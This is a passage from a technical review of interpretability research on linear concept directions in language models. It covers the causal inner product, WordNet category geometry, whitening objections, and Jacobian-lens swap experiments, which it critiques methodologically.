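|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| mammal | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | (2, −2) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

"Mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 2), which is at right angles to "animal". This holds for any category and its parent, by the main theorem. The difference separates mammals from other animals. If it were not at right angles to the animal vector, making the text more about animals would also change the odds of mammals against other animals. For the same reason, "bird" minus "mammal" is at right angles to "animal" and to "animal" minus "plant".

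Park and colleagues also show that the vectors for mutually exclusive categories form a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can give the categories any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on a line, moving along that line could not raise the probability of fish without changing the odds of mammal versus bird.

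### The WordNet experiments

Park and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma-2B, whose unembedding vectors have 2,048 coordinates, using categories from WordNet. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. Each word had to be a single token, so they could not test names such as Babe Ruth, which *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives as an example of a member of the category of baseball players.

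Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each category with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words are close together and far from other words. They used 70 per cent of the category's words for the estimate and tested it by projecting the other 30 per cent onto the vector. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most categories, the projections were close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words. When they randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the projections of the held-out words fell to about 0.

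This is good evidence that words in the same category share something that carries over to new members. It is weaker evidence that the vector excludes everything else, because the theorem requires the mammal vector to give 0 even for birds and fish, and few of the random words would have been that closely related to the category.

Park and colleagues then added to context vectors the direction from one category to another. The table shows the average change in log-odds, with the standard deviation across word pairs.

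| Direction added | Change in the target contrast | Lower-level contrast | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The lower-level contrasts barely changed on average, but the log-odds between individual pairs of words did. A typical change for a mammal and a reptile was 1.22, which multiplies their odds by 3.4. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from all the words, including those in the test. As in the king-to-queen experiment, the changes are the same for every text, so this test is another way of measuring angles between vectors.

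### Right angles among random vectors

The main objection is that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles. Their dot product is a sum of many positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. In d dimensions, the average absolute cosine similarity is about √(2 / (πd)), which is 0.0125 in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 and 0.018 in the 2,048 of Gemma-2B. In LLaMA-2's space, only about one random pair in 700 would have a similarity above 0.05 or below −0.05. A heatmap of similarities between 27 random directions would therefore show values near zero almost everywhere off the diagonal.

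Whitening pushes vectors further towards right angles. Suppose a vocabulary varies ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) then have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by ten, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), two vectors at right angles.

A similar effect holds for any vocabulary. If we draw two tokens at random and subtract the mean vector from each, the root mean square of their dot product is at least 1/√d times their average squared length. Whitening reaches this minimum exactly, so it makes randomly chosen tokens as close to perpendicular, by this measure, as any linear change of coordinates can, whatever the tokens mean.

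*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection and tests it with the original code. The critics had ChatGPT compile lists of words for emotions such as joy and sadness. They also made up five nonsense categories, each of around a hundred unrelated objects. They estimated category vectors and plotted the words in the planes and three-dimensional spaces that these vectors span, as Park and colleagues had done for animals.

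Both sets of categories gave the same results as the animals. Joy words were nearly at right angles to the sadness vector, and the nonsense categories formed simplices and showed the same right angles as the real hierarchy. The critics also replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers, and the animal categories still formed the same shapes. They conclude that the right angles and simplices arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces.

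The result for emotions is the least damaging to the theory. The theory treats joy and sadness as two categories of emotion, like mammals and birds, so the sadness vector should give joy words a value of 0. The critics instead expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions because they are opposites. But opposites tend to occur in similar contexts, such as after "She was overcome with", which is a reason to expect their vectors to be similar.

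The nonsense categories are a much more serious problem, because they show that neither right angles nor simplices are evidence of a real category. Three random points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, which practically never happens in 2,048 dimensions. But the critics plotted the words and did not test held-out members. With so many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any list of a hundred words from the rest, but for a nonsense category that direction should be useless on new members. The shuffled vocabulary failed in this way in Park and colleagues' experiment. The objection therefore undermines the geometric results but not the finding that real categories have vectors that generalise to new members.

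### Parents, children and shared words

High dimension alone does not explain why the difference between a child's vector and its parent's vector is at a right angle to the parent's. If the two vectors were unrelated and equally long, subtracting the parent from the child would give a vector whose cosine similarity with the parent is −0.71. Park and colleagues found a similarity close to 0 with the true parent, but far from 0 when they paired each category with a randomly chosen parent.

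However, the shuffled vocabulary also passed this test. Park and colleagues attribute this in an appendix to their estimated vectors being similar to the average of a category's words. Suppose a parent category has four words whose vectors are at right angles and have length 1, and the child category consists of two of them. In coordinates along the four words, the parent's average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the child's is (½, ½, 0, 0), and their difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). This difference is at right angles to the parent's average whatever the words are, so "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would pass as a subcategory of any larger list that contained them.

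To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 70 per cent of each category's words, so the parent category's sample no longer included every word in the child category's sample.

| Unembedding vectors | Similarity using all words | Similarity using separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| real | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| shuffled | close to 0 | around −0.2 |

They take this to show that the right angles reflect meaning. We would expect the shuffled result from unrelated vectors, which give a similarity of about −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent. The real vectors must differ from unrelated ones in some way that keeps the similarity near 0.

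The simplest explanation for the right angles is that all animal words share a component. The average of any large sample of animals then extends about equally far along the animal vector, and subtracting the parent vector removes this shared part. The same would happen with a random half of the animal words, or with animals whose names start with a letter from A to M. The test can therefore show that "animal" is a real category in Gemma, but not that "mammal" is a real subcategory of it. Comparing real subcategories with random subsets of the same parent would settle this, but neither the shuffled vocabulary nor the random parents provide that comparison.

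Without whitening, the right angles between parents and children disappeared in Gemma-2B. Park and colleagues see this as a reason to use the causal inner product, but a critic could just as well see it as a sign that whitening produces the right angles.

### Whether the blocks answer the objection

Related concepts are not at right angles, which is the best reply to the objection. If high dimension alone explained the right angles, the heatmap for LLaMA-2 would have no blocks. The blocks show that the method can detect at least some relations, so an empty cell means that it found no relation of similar strength.

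But some blocks would appear even if the vectors had no meaning, because verb⇒past form and verb⇒"-ing" form both subtract the base form. For example, three such differences are "accepted" minus "accept", "accepting" minus "accept" and "accepts" minus "accept". If the vectors for these four words were equally long and at right angles to each other, any two of the differences would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Averaging over many verbs doesn't change this, as long as the lists contain the same verbs.

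The same happens with languages. English⇒French adds the French words and French⇒German subtracts them. If the two lists share most of their French words, unrelated vectors would give a similarity of about −0.5, which the heatmap displays as 0.5. The high similarity of these two directions in LLaMA-2 is therefore not clear evidence for the causal inner product, because whitened vectors without any meaning would produce it too.

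Overlaps between concepts with no words in common are better evidence. In the WordNet experiments, categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, had similar vectors. This similarity disappeared when the vocabulary was shuffled, while the similarity between parent and child categories remained. Hardly any word names both a mammal and a bird, so the similarity between those categories must come from how Gemma represents their words rather than from shared words.

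This answers the claim that the geometry contains no information about meaning, but it also creates a problem for the theory. Park and colleagues predicted the similarity because the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the animal vector. In the earlier example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) both contain the animal vector (2, 0), yet they are at right angles. They have to be if the mammal vector gives 0 for bird words and the bird vector is the average of those words. If Gemma's vectors for the two categories are similar, and each is close to its category's average, then the mammal vector gives a positive value for birds, which departs from the ideal representation that the theorem assumes.

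*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* predicts that the strongest principal components of word vectors separate the broadest categories and that later components separate progressively narrower ones. For example, one component might separate animals from plants and a later one mammals from birds. The paper found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

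Empty cells are harder to interpret than blocks, because a direction that represents nothing would be nearly at right angles to every other direction and so would appear separable from all of them. This could apply to thing⇒part, which didn't seem to have a direction in LLaMA-2.

Noise in the word lists also makes related concepts look separable. Suppose two concepts have a true similarity of 0.3, but each estimated direction has a similarity of only 0.5 with the true direction because it is an average over a few imperfect pairs. If the errors are unrelated, the measured similarity will be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075, and the heatmap will show almost no similarity between the two concepts.

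### Eight languages in newer models

Marinov and colleagues applied the causal inner product to their 28 pairs of European languages. They acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce right angles by itself. They therefore focus on the pairs of directions that are not at right angles, which is more informative than counting the empty cells in the heatmap.

The 28 directions form 378 pairs. In 168 of these, the two directions share a language, so we would expect them to overlap even if the vectors for different languages were unrelated. The other 210 pairs are more informative because they share no language. In Qwen3-4B, most of them were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions broadly followed known relationships between languages. Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are largely separable but not independent. They warn that a safety filter or steering vector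 designed for one language could therefore have unintended effects in another.

The exceptions make it unlikely that the geometry is just noise. But larger values also occurred for languages that the model represents poorly, so an overlap doesn't always mean that two languages are similar. The word lists may also contribute to the larger values. Marinov and colleagues used Google Translate for four of the languages, and they describe all their word pairs as a practical substitute for ideal counterfactual pairs.

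The right angles here don't show that the concepts are separable. Under the 2023 definition, English⇒French and German⇒Spanish are not separable, because a word in English or French cannot also be in German or Spanish. If directions like these are at right angles, right angles also occur between concepts that cannot vary independently. Marinov and colleagues use a looser definition, based only on whether changing one concept affects the distribution of the other.

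Language families allow a sharper test. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish both go from a Germanic to a Romance language, so they should overlap if the model represents the families. German⇒Dutch and French⇒Spanish each stay within a family, so they should not overlap with each other. The two directions in each comparison have no language in common, and if they were unrelated, their overlap would be near zero in both cases.

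Marinov and colleagues found that English, German, Dutch and Swedish form a tetrahedron in Qwen3-4B that is approximately at right angles to the direction for Germanic languages as a whole. Neither result is surprising. Any four points that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron, and if four unrelated language vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, their average is at right angles to every edge between them.

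Closely related languages were closer together in the tetrahedron, which is more informative. Shared spelling may explain part of this, and Marinov and colleagues mention spelling as one of the things that related languages share. "Hand" is spelled the same in English, Dutch and Swedish, and if all three words are the same token, they have the same unembedding vector.

### What a convincing control would look like

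In a better experiment, researchers would decide which concepts are separable and which are related before measuring any angles. The word lists for different concepts should share no words and should be similar in length, word frequency and capitalization. Each direction should also have to predict the vector differences for held-out word pairs, so that a relation without a direction, like thing⇒part, doesn't count as separable from everything else.

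Researchers should then apply the same procedure to nonsense concepts, made by swapping words of similar frequency between the lists. Another comparison would keep the amount of variation that whitening corrects but randomise its directions. If related concepts overlapped more than nonsense concepts, and the overlap depended on the real covariance directions, neither high dimension nor whitening in general could explain the result.

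Even this experiment could not distinguish separable concepts from unrelated noise, because both should give angles close to 90 degrees. Distinguishing them would require changing whether two concepts are separable while keeping everything else the same. Jiang and colleagues' artificial data would be suitable, since the researcher decides which combinations of concepts exist. The researcher could train one small model on data in which two concepts occur in all four combinations, and another on data in which one combination is missing. If the causal inner product measures separability, the angle between the two concepts' directions should be close to 90 degrees in the first model and clearly different in the second.

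## Whether output directions match directions inside the network

The log-odds identity, the measurement theorem and the causal inner product all relate unembedding vectors to the context vector, which a model computes only at the end. Most of the computation happens earlier. "Queen" minus "king" can describe any of that computation only if it corresponds to some direction in the earlier hidden states.

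### Theorems about the last layer, experiments in the middle

The proofs of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, because they start from the formula for the logits. That formula doesn't apply to the hidden state at, say, layer 15 of 32, which the remaining layers still have to transform. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that researchers often cite these proofs to justify linear methods at such layers anyway.

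In experiments, concept directions are usually easier to find before the last layer. According to the survey, probes and steering vectors for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. In a 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors both worked best at layer 15 for a range of behaviours that included refusal and flattery. Studies found non-linear shapes, such as the spirals for numbers, most often at the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

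The survey also distinguishes two claims that the literature often conflates. The first is that a concept is readable, meaning that a linear formula can predict it from the hidden state with a small enough error. The second is that the model uses this representation, meaning that altering it changes the output as a real change in the concept would. A probe can establish only the first claim. The survey proposes that anyone making either claim should name the model, layer, concept and set of texts.

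A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the exact concept chosen. The survey describes a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes classified stones as black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers when the classes were "my stone" and "your stone".

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues argue that reading and steering can be linked at any layer. If v is both the probe and the vector added to the hidden state h, then

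(h + αv) · v = h · v + α‖v‖²,

so adding v raises the probe's reading. This is true, but it uses the same vector for both purposes, which is what caused unwanted changes in the sheared toy model. It also shows only that the probe's own reading rises, not that the later layers respond to the change.

### High-variance and low-variance directions

Acharya and colleagues compared output directions with directions inside the network, using Park and colleagues' 27 concepts and 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each word pair, they subtracted one word's final-layer hidden state from the other's. They then averaged these activation differences over each concept's pairs.

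Next, they scored these averages the same way as word-pair differences. A vector gets a negative score if it lies disproportionately in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little. To compute the score, they went through the directions from highest to lowest variance, adding up each direction's share of the total variance and its share of the concept vector's squared length. The score is 0 if both running totals grow at the same rate.

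The activation differences had negative scores in all 17 models, averaging −0.28. Word-pair differences for the same concepts had positive scores, as already reported for four of the models.

| Model | Word-pair differences | Random token pairs | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.046 | −0.095 | −0.356 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.103 | −0.124 | −0.140 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.073 | −0.117 | −0.389 |
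| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.056 | −0.071 | −0.436 |

The difference between the unembedding vectors for "queen" and "king" and the corresponding difference between hidden states tend to lie in different parts of the space. The finding about hidden states hardly changed when Acharya and colleagues added 15 more relations from BATS, subtracted the mean unembedding vector first, or weighted tokens by frequency.

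However, random directions also have negative scores, between −0.16 and −0.28 depending on the model, so a negative score is less remarkable than it seems. In eight of the models, the top tenth of the directions held between 26 and 40 per cent of the variance, but a random vector has only about 10 per cent of its squared length there. The activation differences were further towards the low-variance end than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models, all except the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

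Acharya and colleagues worried that subtraction itself might produce the effect, since it cancels whatever two paired words have in common. They repeated the measurement with methods that don't use subtraction. Features from sparse autoencoders scored between −0.19 and −0.28, and linear probes scored −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. But these scores are within the range for random directions, which scored −0.175 in Qwen2.5-3B, so they don't fully remove the worry.

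### What the inverse covariance predicts

The theory of Park and colleagues could explain why the two kinds of vector differ. In this theory, multiplying a word-pair difference g by the inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹, gives a step between context vectors. If g has component aᵢ along a direction with variance λᵢ, the multiplication changes that component to aᵢ / λᵢ, which shrinks the high-variance components relative to the others.

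In the sheared toy model, the two directions have variances of 2.62 and 0.38. The gender difference (2, 2) has 95 per cent of its squared length in the high-variance direction. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives (0, 2), which has 28 per cent of its squared length in that direction. A random vector would have 50 per cent on average, so the product lies closer to the low-variance direction than an average random vector.

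The same should hold in a real model if the squared length of word-pair differences is spread roughly in proportion to variance, as a score near 0 suggests. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then spreads the squared length in inverse proportion to variance. The theory therefore predicts that activation differences have negative scores that are lower than those of random directions, as in 13 of the 17 models.

Acharya and colleagues define the causal inner product with the same matrix but don't draw this link. They propose instead that the layers rotate concepts out of the high-variance directions, which they associate with grammar. One could test the link by multiplying each word-pair difference by Σ⁻¹ and measuring the angle between the result and the activation difference for the same concept. The scores alone can't replace this test because they don't compare the two vectors directly.

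Another reason for caution is that the theory is about contexts that make a female word more likely next, while the activation differences come from hidden states at the words themselves. A female word probably is more likely after "queen", but reading "accepted" instead of "accept" doesn't obviously make another past-tense verb more likely.

The probe results also fit the theory poorly. In the theory, an ideal probe is a word-pair difference that isn't multiplied by Σ⁻¹, so probes should have positive scores, but the trained probes had negative ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, their scores were closer to zero than those of the activation differences (−0.185 against −0.272), while in Llama-3.2-3B the two were almost equal. A trained probe also depends on how the hidden states vary, which might explain some of the discrepancy.

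### Whether the covariance directions help in practice

Acharya and colleagues originally set out to test whether the causal inner product helps to transfer concept directions between languages. They compared a standard method, which finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto another's, with a version that whitens the vectors first. As a control, they also whitened with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances as the real ones but random directions.

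Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and fake whitening beat it in 51.0 per cent. The two did not differ significantly (p = 0.95), and neither was noticeably better than no whitening. This is evidence against using the directions of Σ for this purpose.

The transfer result is weaker evidence against the theory. Whitening multiplies unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2), so context vectors must be multiplied by Σ^(1/2) to keep the logits unchanged. The transfer method multiplies its concept vectors by Σ^(−1/2) before the rotation. If those vectors come from hidden states, the theory requires multiplying them by Σ^(1/2) instead.

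Acharya and colleagues also tested whether low-variance directions are safer for steering. They took the parts of each concept vector that lie along the tenth of directions with the highest variance and the tenth with the lowest, and added each part separately to hidden states in the second half of the network. They then measured how much worse the model predicted ten Wikipedia passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 383 per cent and the low-variance part by 223 per cent.

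Many of the 30 settings damaged the model too badly for the comparison to mean much. Of the 13 usable settings, seven showed a significant difference, and in all seven the high-variance part did more damage. Those seven came from four of the five models. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cut-off for usable settings after seeing the results.

Vectors that do less damage may also steer less. At the last layer, adding a vector v changes each token's logit by u · v, where u is the token's unembedding vector. If v lies in low-variance directions, these changes vary little across the vocabulary, so the output barely changes in any respect. Acharya and colleagues say they haven't tested whether steering along low-variance directions still changes the concept as strongly.

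Their scores don't support extending the theory to earlier layers either. The average score was −0.009 for the input embeddings, −0.171 after the first layer and −0.295 halfway through the network. The score after the first layer is about what random directions would give, as we would expect if early hidden states used different coordinates from the output table.

### Carrying a difference back through the layers

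To compare an output direction with an earlier hidden state, we need to know how the later layers transform that state. The transformation is non-linear, but it is approximately linear for small changes to the state. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of this linear approximation, and each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final hidden state changes with one coordinate of the earlier state.

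Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used this matrix to build the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian depends on the text, so they averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and over positions. They included the effect of each hidden state on all later positions as well as its own, so the J-lens measures how a hidden state tends to affect what the model outputs now or later.

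Each token gets a J-lens vector at each layer, which is its unembedding vector multiplied by the transposed average Jacobian:

v(a) = Jᵀ u(a).

Subtracting two of these vectors gives

v(a) − v(b) = Jᵀ u(a) − Jᵀ u(b) = Jᵀ (u(a) − u(b)).

A difference of J-lens vectors is therefore the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors, mapped back through the average effect of the later layers. If we fold in the final normalisation's gain and hold its scale fixed, a small change d to the earlier hidden state changes the log-odds between words a and b by roughly d · Jᵀ (u(a) − u(b)) on average.

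Suppose an early layer of the toy model represents gender in the first coordinate, and the later layers swap the two coordinates. At the output, "queen" minus "king" is (0, 2), which becomes (2, 0) when carried back through the swap to the early layer. An early hidden state of (1, 0) has a dot product of 2 with the carried-back difference, which correctly favours "queen", but 0 with the original difference.

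Because J is the same for all words at a given layer, word-pair differences that are parallel at the output stay parallel when carried back to that layer, unless J reduces them to zero. But the angles between different concepts can change, so two directions that are perpendicular in the unembedding matrix may not be perpendicular in the middle of the network.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

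The older logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to an earlier hidden state, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This is equivalent to setting the Jacobian J in the formula above to the identity matrix. The approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, and few additions remain.

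The approximation fails in earlier layers. A hidden state starts out as an input embedding, which in untied models is nearly orthogonal to the same token's unembedding vector. At some point the layers have to convert input coordinates to output coordinates, and until they do, the hidden state's dot product with an unembedding vector has no clear meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before about 58 per cent of the network's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

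The tuned lens tries to correct for the change of coordinates by learning a formula A h + k for each layer. Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector k so that the resulting predictions match the model's final output. For a word-pair difference δ, this gives

(A h + k) · δ = h · Aᵀδ + k · δ.

The last term doesn't depend on the hidden state. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, A was close to the identity, and almost all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from k. The tuned lens predicted the output better there mainly because it had learned which tokens are common, not because it decoded the hidden state better.

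In later layers, the formula trained to predict the output tended to give the final answer too early. On the Mars example, it returned "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. Such a formula can use any clue that correlates with the answer, even if the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

In six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens ranked that step higher than the other two methods did, though in two sets it was only modestly better than the logit lens. Removing a hidden state's component along the J-lens vector for that step changed the output about twice as much on multi-step questions. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The developers of the J-lens made this comparison and chose prompts whose intermediate steps were single tokens, which suits their method.

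### How the match changes with depth

In Sonnet 4.5, the unembedding vectors and J-lens vectors for the same tokens were nearly at right angles through the first third of the network. Between 38 and 58 per cent of the depth, their average cosine similarity rose from near 0 to about 0.7, which still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. It approached 1 in the last few layers.

These numbers are for single-token vectors, and the match could be worse for word-pair differences. All tokens may share a component that raises every similarity but cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. Gurnee and colleagues didn't report the similarities for differences.

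In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gave noisy and mostly uninterpretable results. Its vectors also occupied only a small part of the space there, which would make parallel directions easy to find but hard to interpret. For example, if all J-lens vectors lay on a single line, every carried-back difference would be parallel or opposite to every other, whatever the words meant.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the J-lens fails to detect them. An average Jacobian is least likely to be accurate where many layers remain, because their effect can vary more from text to text. But an experiment that didn't use the J-lens for its measurements suggests that the boundary isn't only a defect of the lens. The researchers replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in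 varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other.

The last few layers also differ because the last hidden state has to determine the next token, and a concept that doesn't affect that token can disappear. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens returned "orange" at a range of layers, but in the final layers it returned the rest of the word being copied. This may help explain why many concepts are easiest to read in the middle of a network.

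### Swapping one word for another

The strongest evidence that these directions matter inside the network comes from interventions. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues find the amounts p and q of two J-lens vectors, v(a) and v(b), that best fit the hidden state. They then exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone. The new hidden state is

h′ = h + (p − q)(v(b) − v(a)) = h + (p − q) Jᵀ (u(b) − u(a)).

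A swap therefore moves the hidden state along the carried-back difference between two words' unembedding vectors. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". When "spider" was swapped for "ant", it answered "6". Neither word appears in the prompt or the answer, so the swap must have affected a step in the computation and not just the probability of writing "ant".

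Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 questions with a known intermediate step. The intended new answer became the most likely one in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that the vector for "ant" simply contains some of the vector for "6", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

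One swap can also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, this kind of swap succeeded 76 times, and doubling its strength raised the number to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original word's J-lens vector had little similarity to the hidden state before the swap.

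These results don't yet show that a concept such as gender has a single direction inside the network, because each swap uses the difference between two particular words, much as Wang and colleagues used "Mary" minus "John". To test this, researchers could average many male–female differences, map the average back to a middle layer, and check whether adding it changes the intermediate step for word pairs left out of the average.

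The swap also brings back the problem of adding a probe to a hidden state. Moving an earlier state along Jᵀδ changes the final state by roughly J Jᵀδ, so it changes the log-odds of another pair with difference δ′ by roughly δ′ · J Jᵀδ. The matrix J Jᵀ thus takes the place of Σ⁻¹ in the steering vectors of Park and colleagues, and separable concepts are not guaranteed to be at right angles under it.

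### Comparison with directions from hidden states

Gurnee and colleagues also built concept directions from hidden states alone and tested how much of their effect came from J-lens vectors. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it in one test, and answer questions with an unspoken intermediate step in another. For each concept, they averaged hidden states from prompts about it and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then approximated this difference with a positive combination of 16 or 25 J-lens vectors, leaving a remainder.

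| | Naming an item | Answering through an intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length explained by J-lens vectors | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Successful swaps with the J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Successful swaps with the explained part | 59% | 61% |
| Successful swaps with the remainder | 5% | 28% |

For naming, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the five most likely outputs. For questions with an intermediate step, the new answer had to be the most likely one.

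J-lens vectors explained only a small part of each hidden-state direction, but that part produced most of the effect. The remainder's success rate on the second test fell from 28 to 6 per cent when Gurnee and colleagues kept it from changing the relevant J-lens components in later layers. The naming test somewhat favours the J-lens, because J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on output words and the test's outcome is an output word. The second test is more convincing because the swapped concept is not the answer.

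A further experiment illustrates that a model may not use a concept even when it can be read from the network. The model saw eight prose passages, none of which named the language it was written in. The J-lens returned the language's name at similar rates whether the model had to identify the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the model changed the language it reported and made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

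So the same direction was readable in all four tasks, but the model used it in only some of them. It was the difference between two language names, whereas the French⇒Spanish direction of Park and colleagues averages translated pairs such as "musique" and "música". Inside the network, naming a language and writing in it can apparently rely on different representations.

All these success rates come from Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts the J-lens for open models. This is a useful demonstration, but not an independent replication of the swap experiments.

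### Concepts without a token of their own

J-lens vectors come from unembedding vectors, so they are also limited to single tokens. In a scenario about blackmail, the J-lens returned only "black", the first piece of the word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore developed a variant, the template lens, that starts from hidden states. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, and averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages.

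With m(w) as the average for word w, m as the average for all words and S as the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the template vector is

t(w) = (S + λI)⁻¹ (m(w) − m),

where λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting the vectors for two words gives

t(a) − t(b) = (S + λI)⁻¹ (m(a) − m(b)),

which is an activation difference multiplied by an inverse covariance. The template lens thus does the reverse of the steering formula of Park and colleagues, because it turns a step between hidden states into a probe.

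If hidden states followed a bell curve in every direction, this should give roughly the same directions as the J-lens. By Stein's lemma, the average gradient of a word's probability would then equal S⁻¹ times the covariance between that probability and the hidden state. This covariance is proportional to m(w) − m. The J-lens computes something close to this gradient, but uses logits instead of probabilities. Real hidden states don't follow a bell curve, so the argument only makes the agreement plausible.

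The template lens and the J-lens did about equally well on single-token concepts, but on longer words the J-lens did much worse while the template lens hardly changed. Swapping the templates for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the first tokens of the names did not. However, the template lens sometimes gave the final answer too early, like the tuned lens, and at the last layer its ten highest-ranked words included the actual next word only 67 per cent of the time.

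### Word arithmetic inside the network

Parallel differences can also appear in hidden states, without using the unembedding vectors. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, repeated the word2vec analogies with hidden states from the smallest LLaMA-2 model. For countries and capitals, they put "She travelled to" before each word and took the hidden state at the word's last token, so the test can include words with several tokens.

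With unmodified hidden states, the arithmetic gave the right word at most about 50 per cent of the time. A hidden state reflects a word's meaning, its spelling and much else, so a difference in spelling, for example, can hide a match in meaning. Suppose the step from "Greece" to "Athens" is (1, 3) and the step from "France" to "Paris" is (1, −3), where the first coordinate represents being a capital and the second represents spelling. The two steps have a cosine similarity of −0.8, although their first coordinates are identical.

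Feucht and colleagues used two groups of attention heads, identified in their earlier work, to isolate such coordinates. Token induction heads copy text literally, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of whole words. The weights of each group give a matrix that keeps mainly the information those heads copy. With the concept matrix applied, accuracy on capitals was comparable to the model's own accuracy when prompted with the same analogies. The token matrix raised accuracy on analogies such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing" from about 30 to about 80 per cent.

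The result supports parallel differences inside the network, but only within parts of the hidden state. It also relies on finding the nearest word, which is a weaker test than measuring whether the differences are parallel. The model may still use such differences. Feucht and colleagues note that *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) found that late MLPs in GPT-2 Medium produce a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added to the hidden state. They speculate that this may be the same kind of vector as "Athens" minus "Greece" in their concept subspace. Neither vector comes from the unembedding matrix. Using a Jacobian to carry the unembedding difference "Athens" minus "Greece" back into the network would show whether all three vectors agree.
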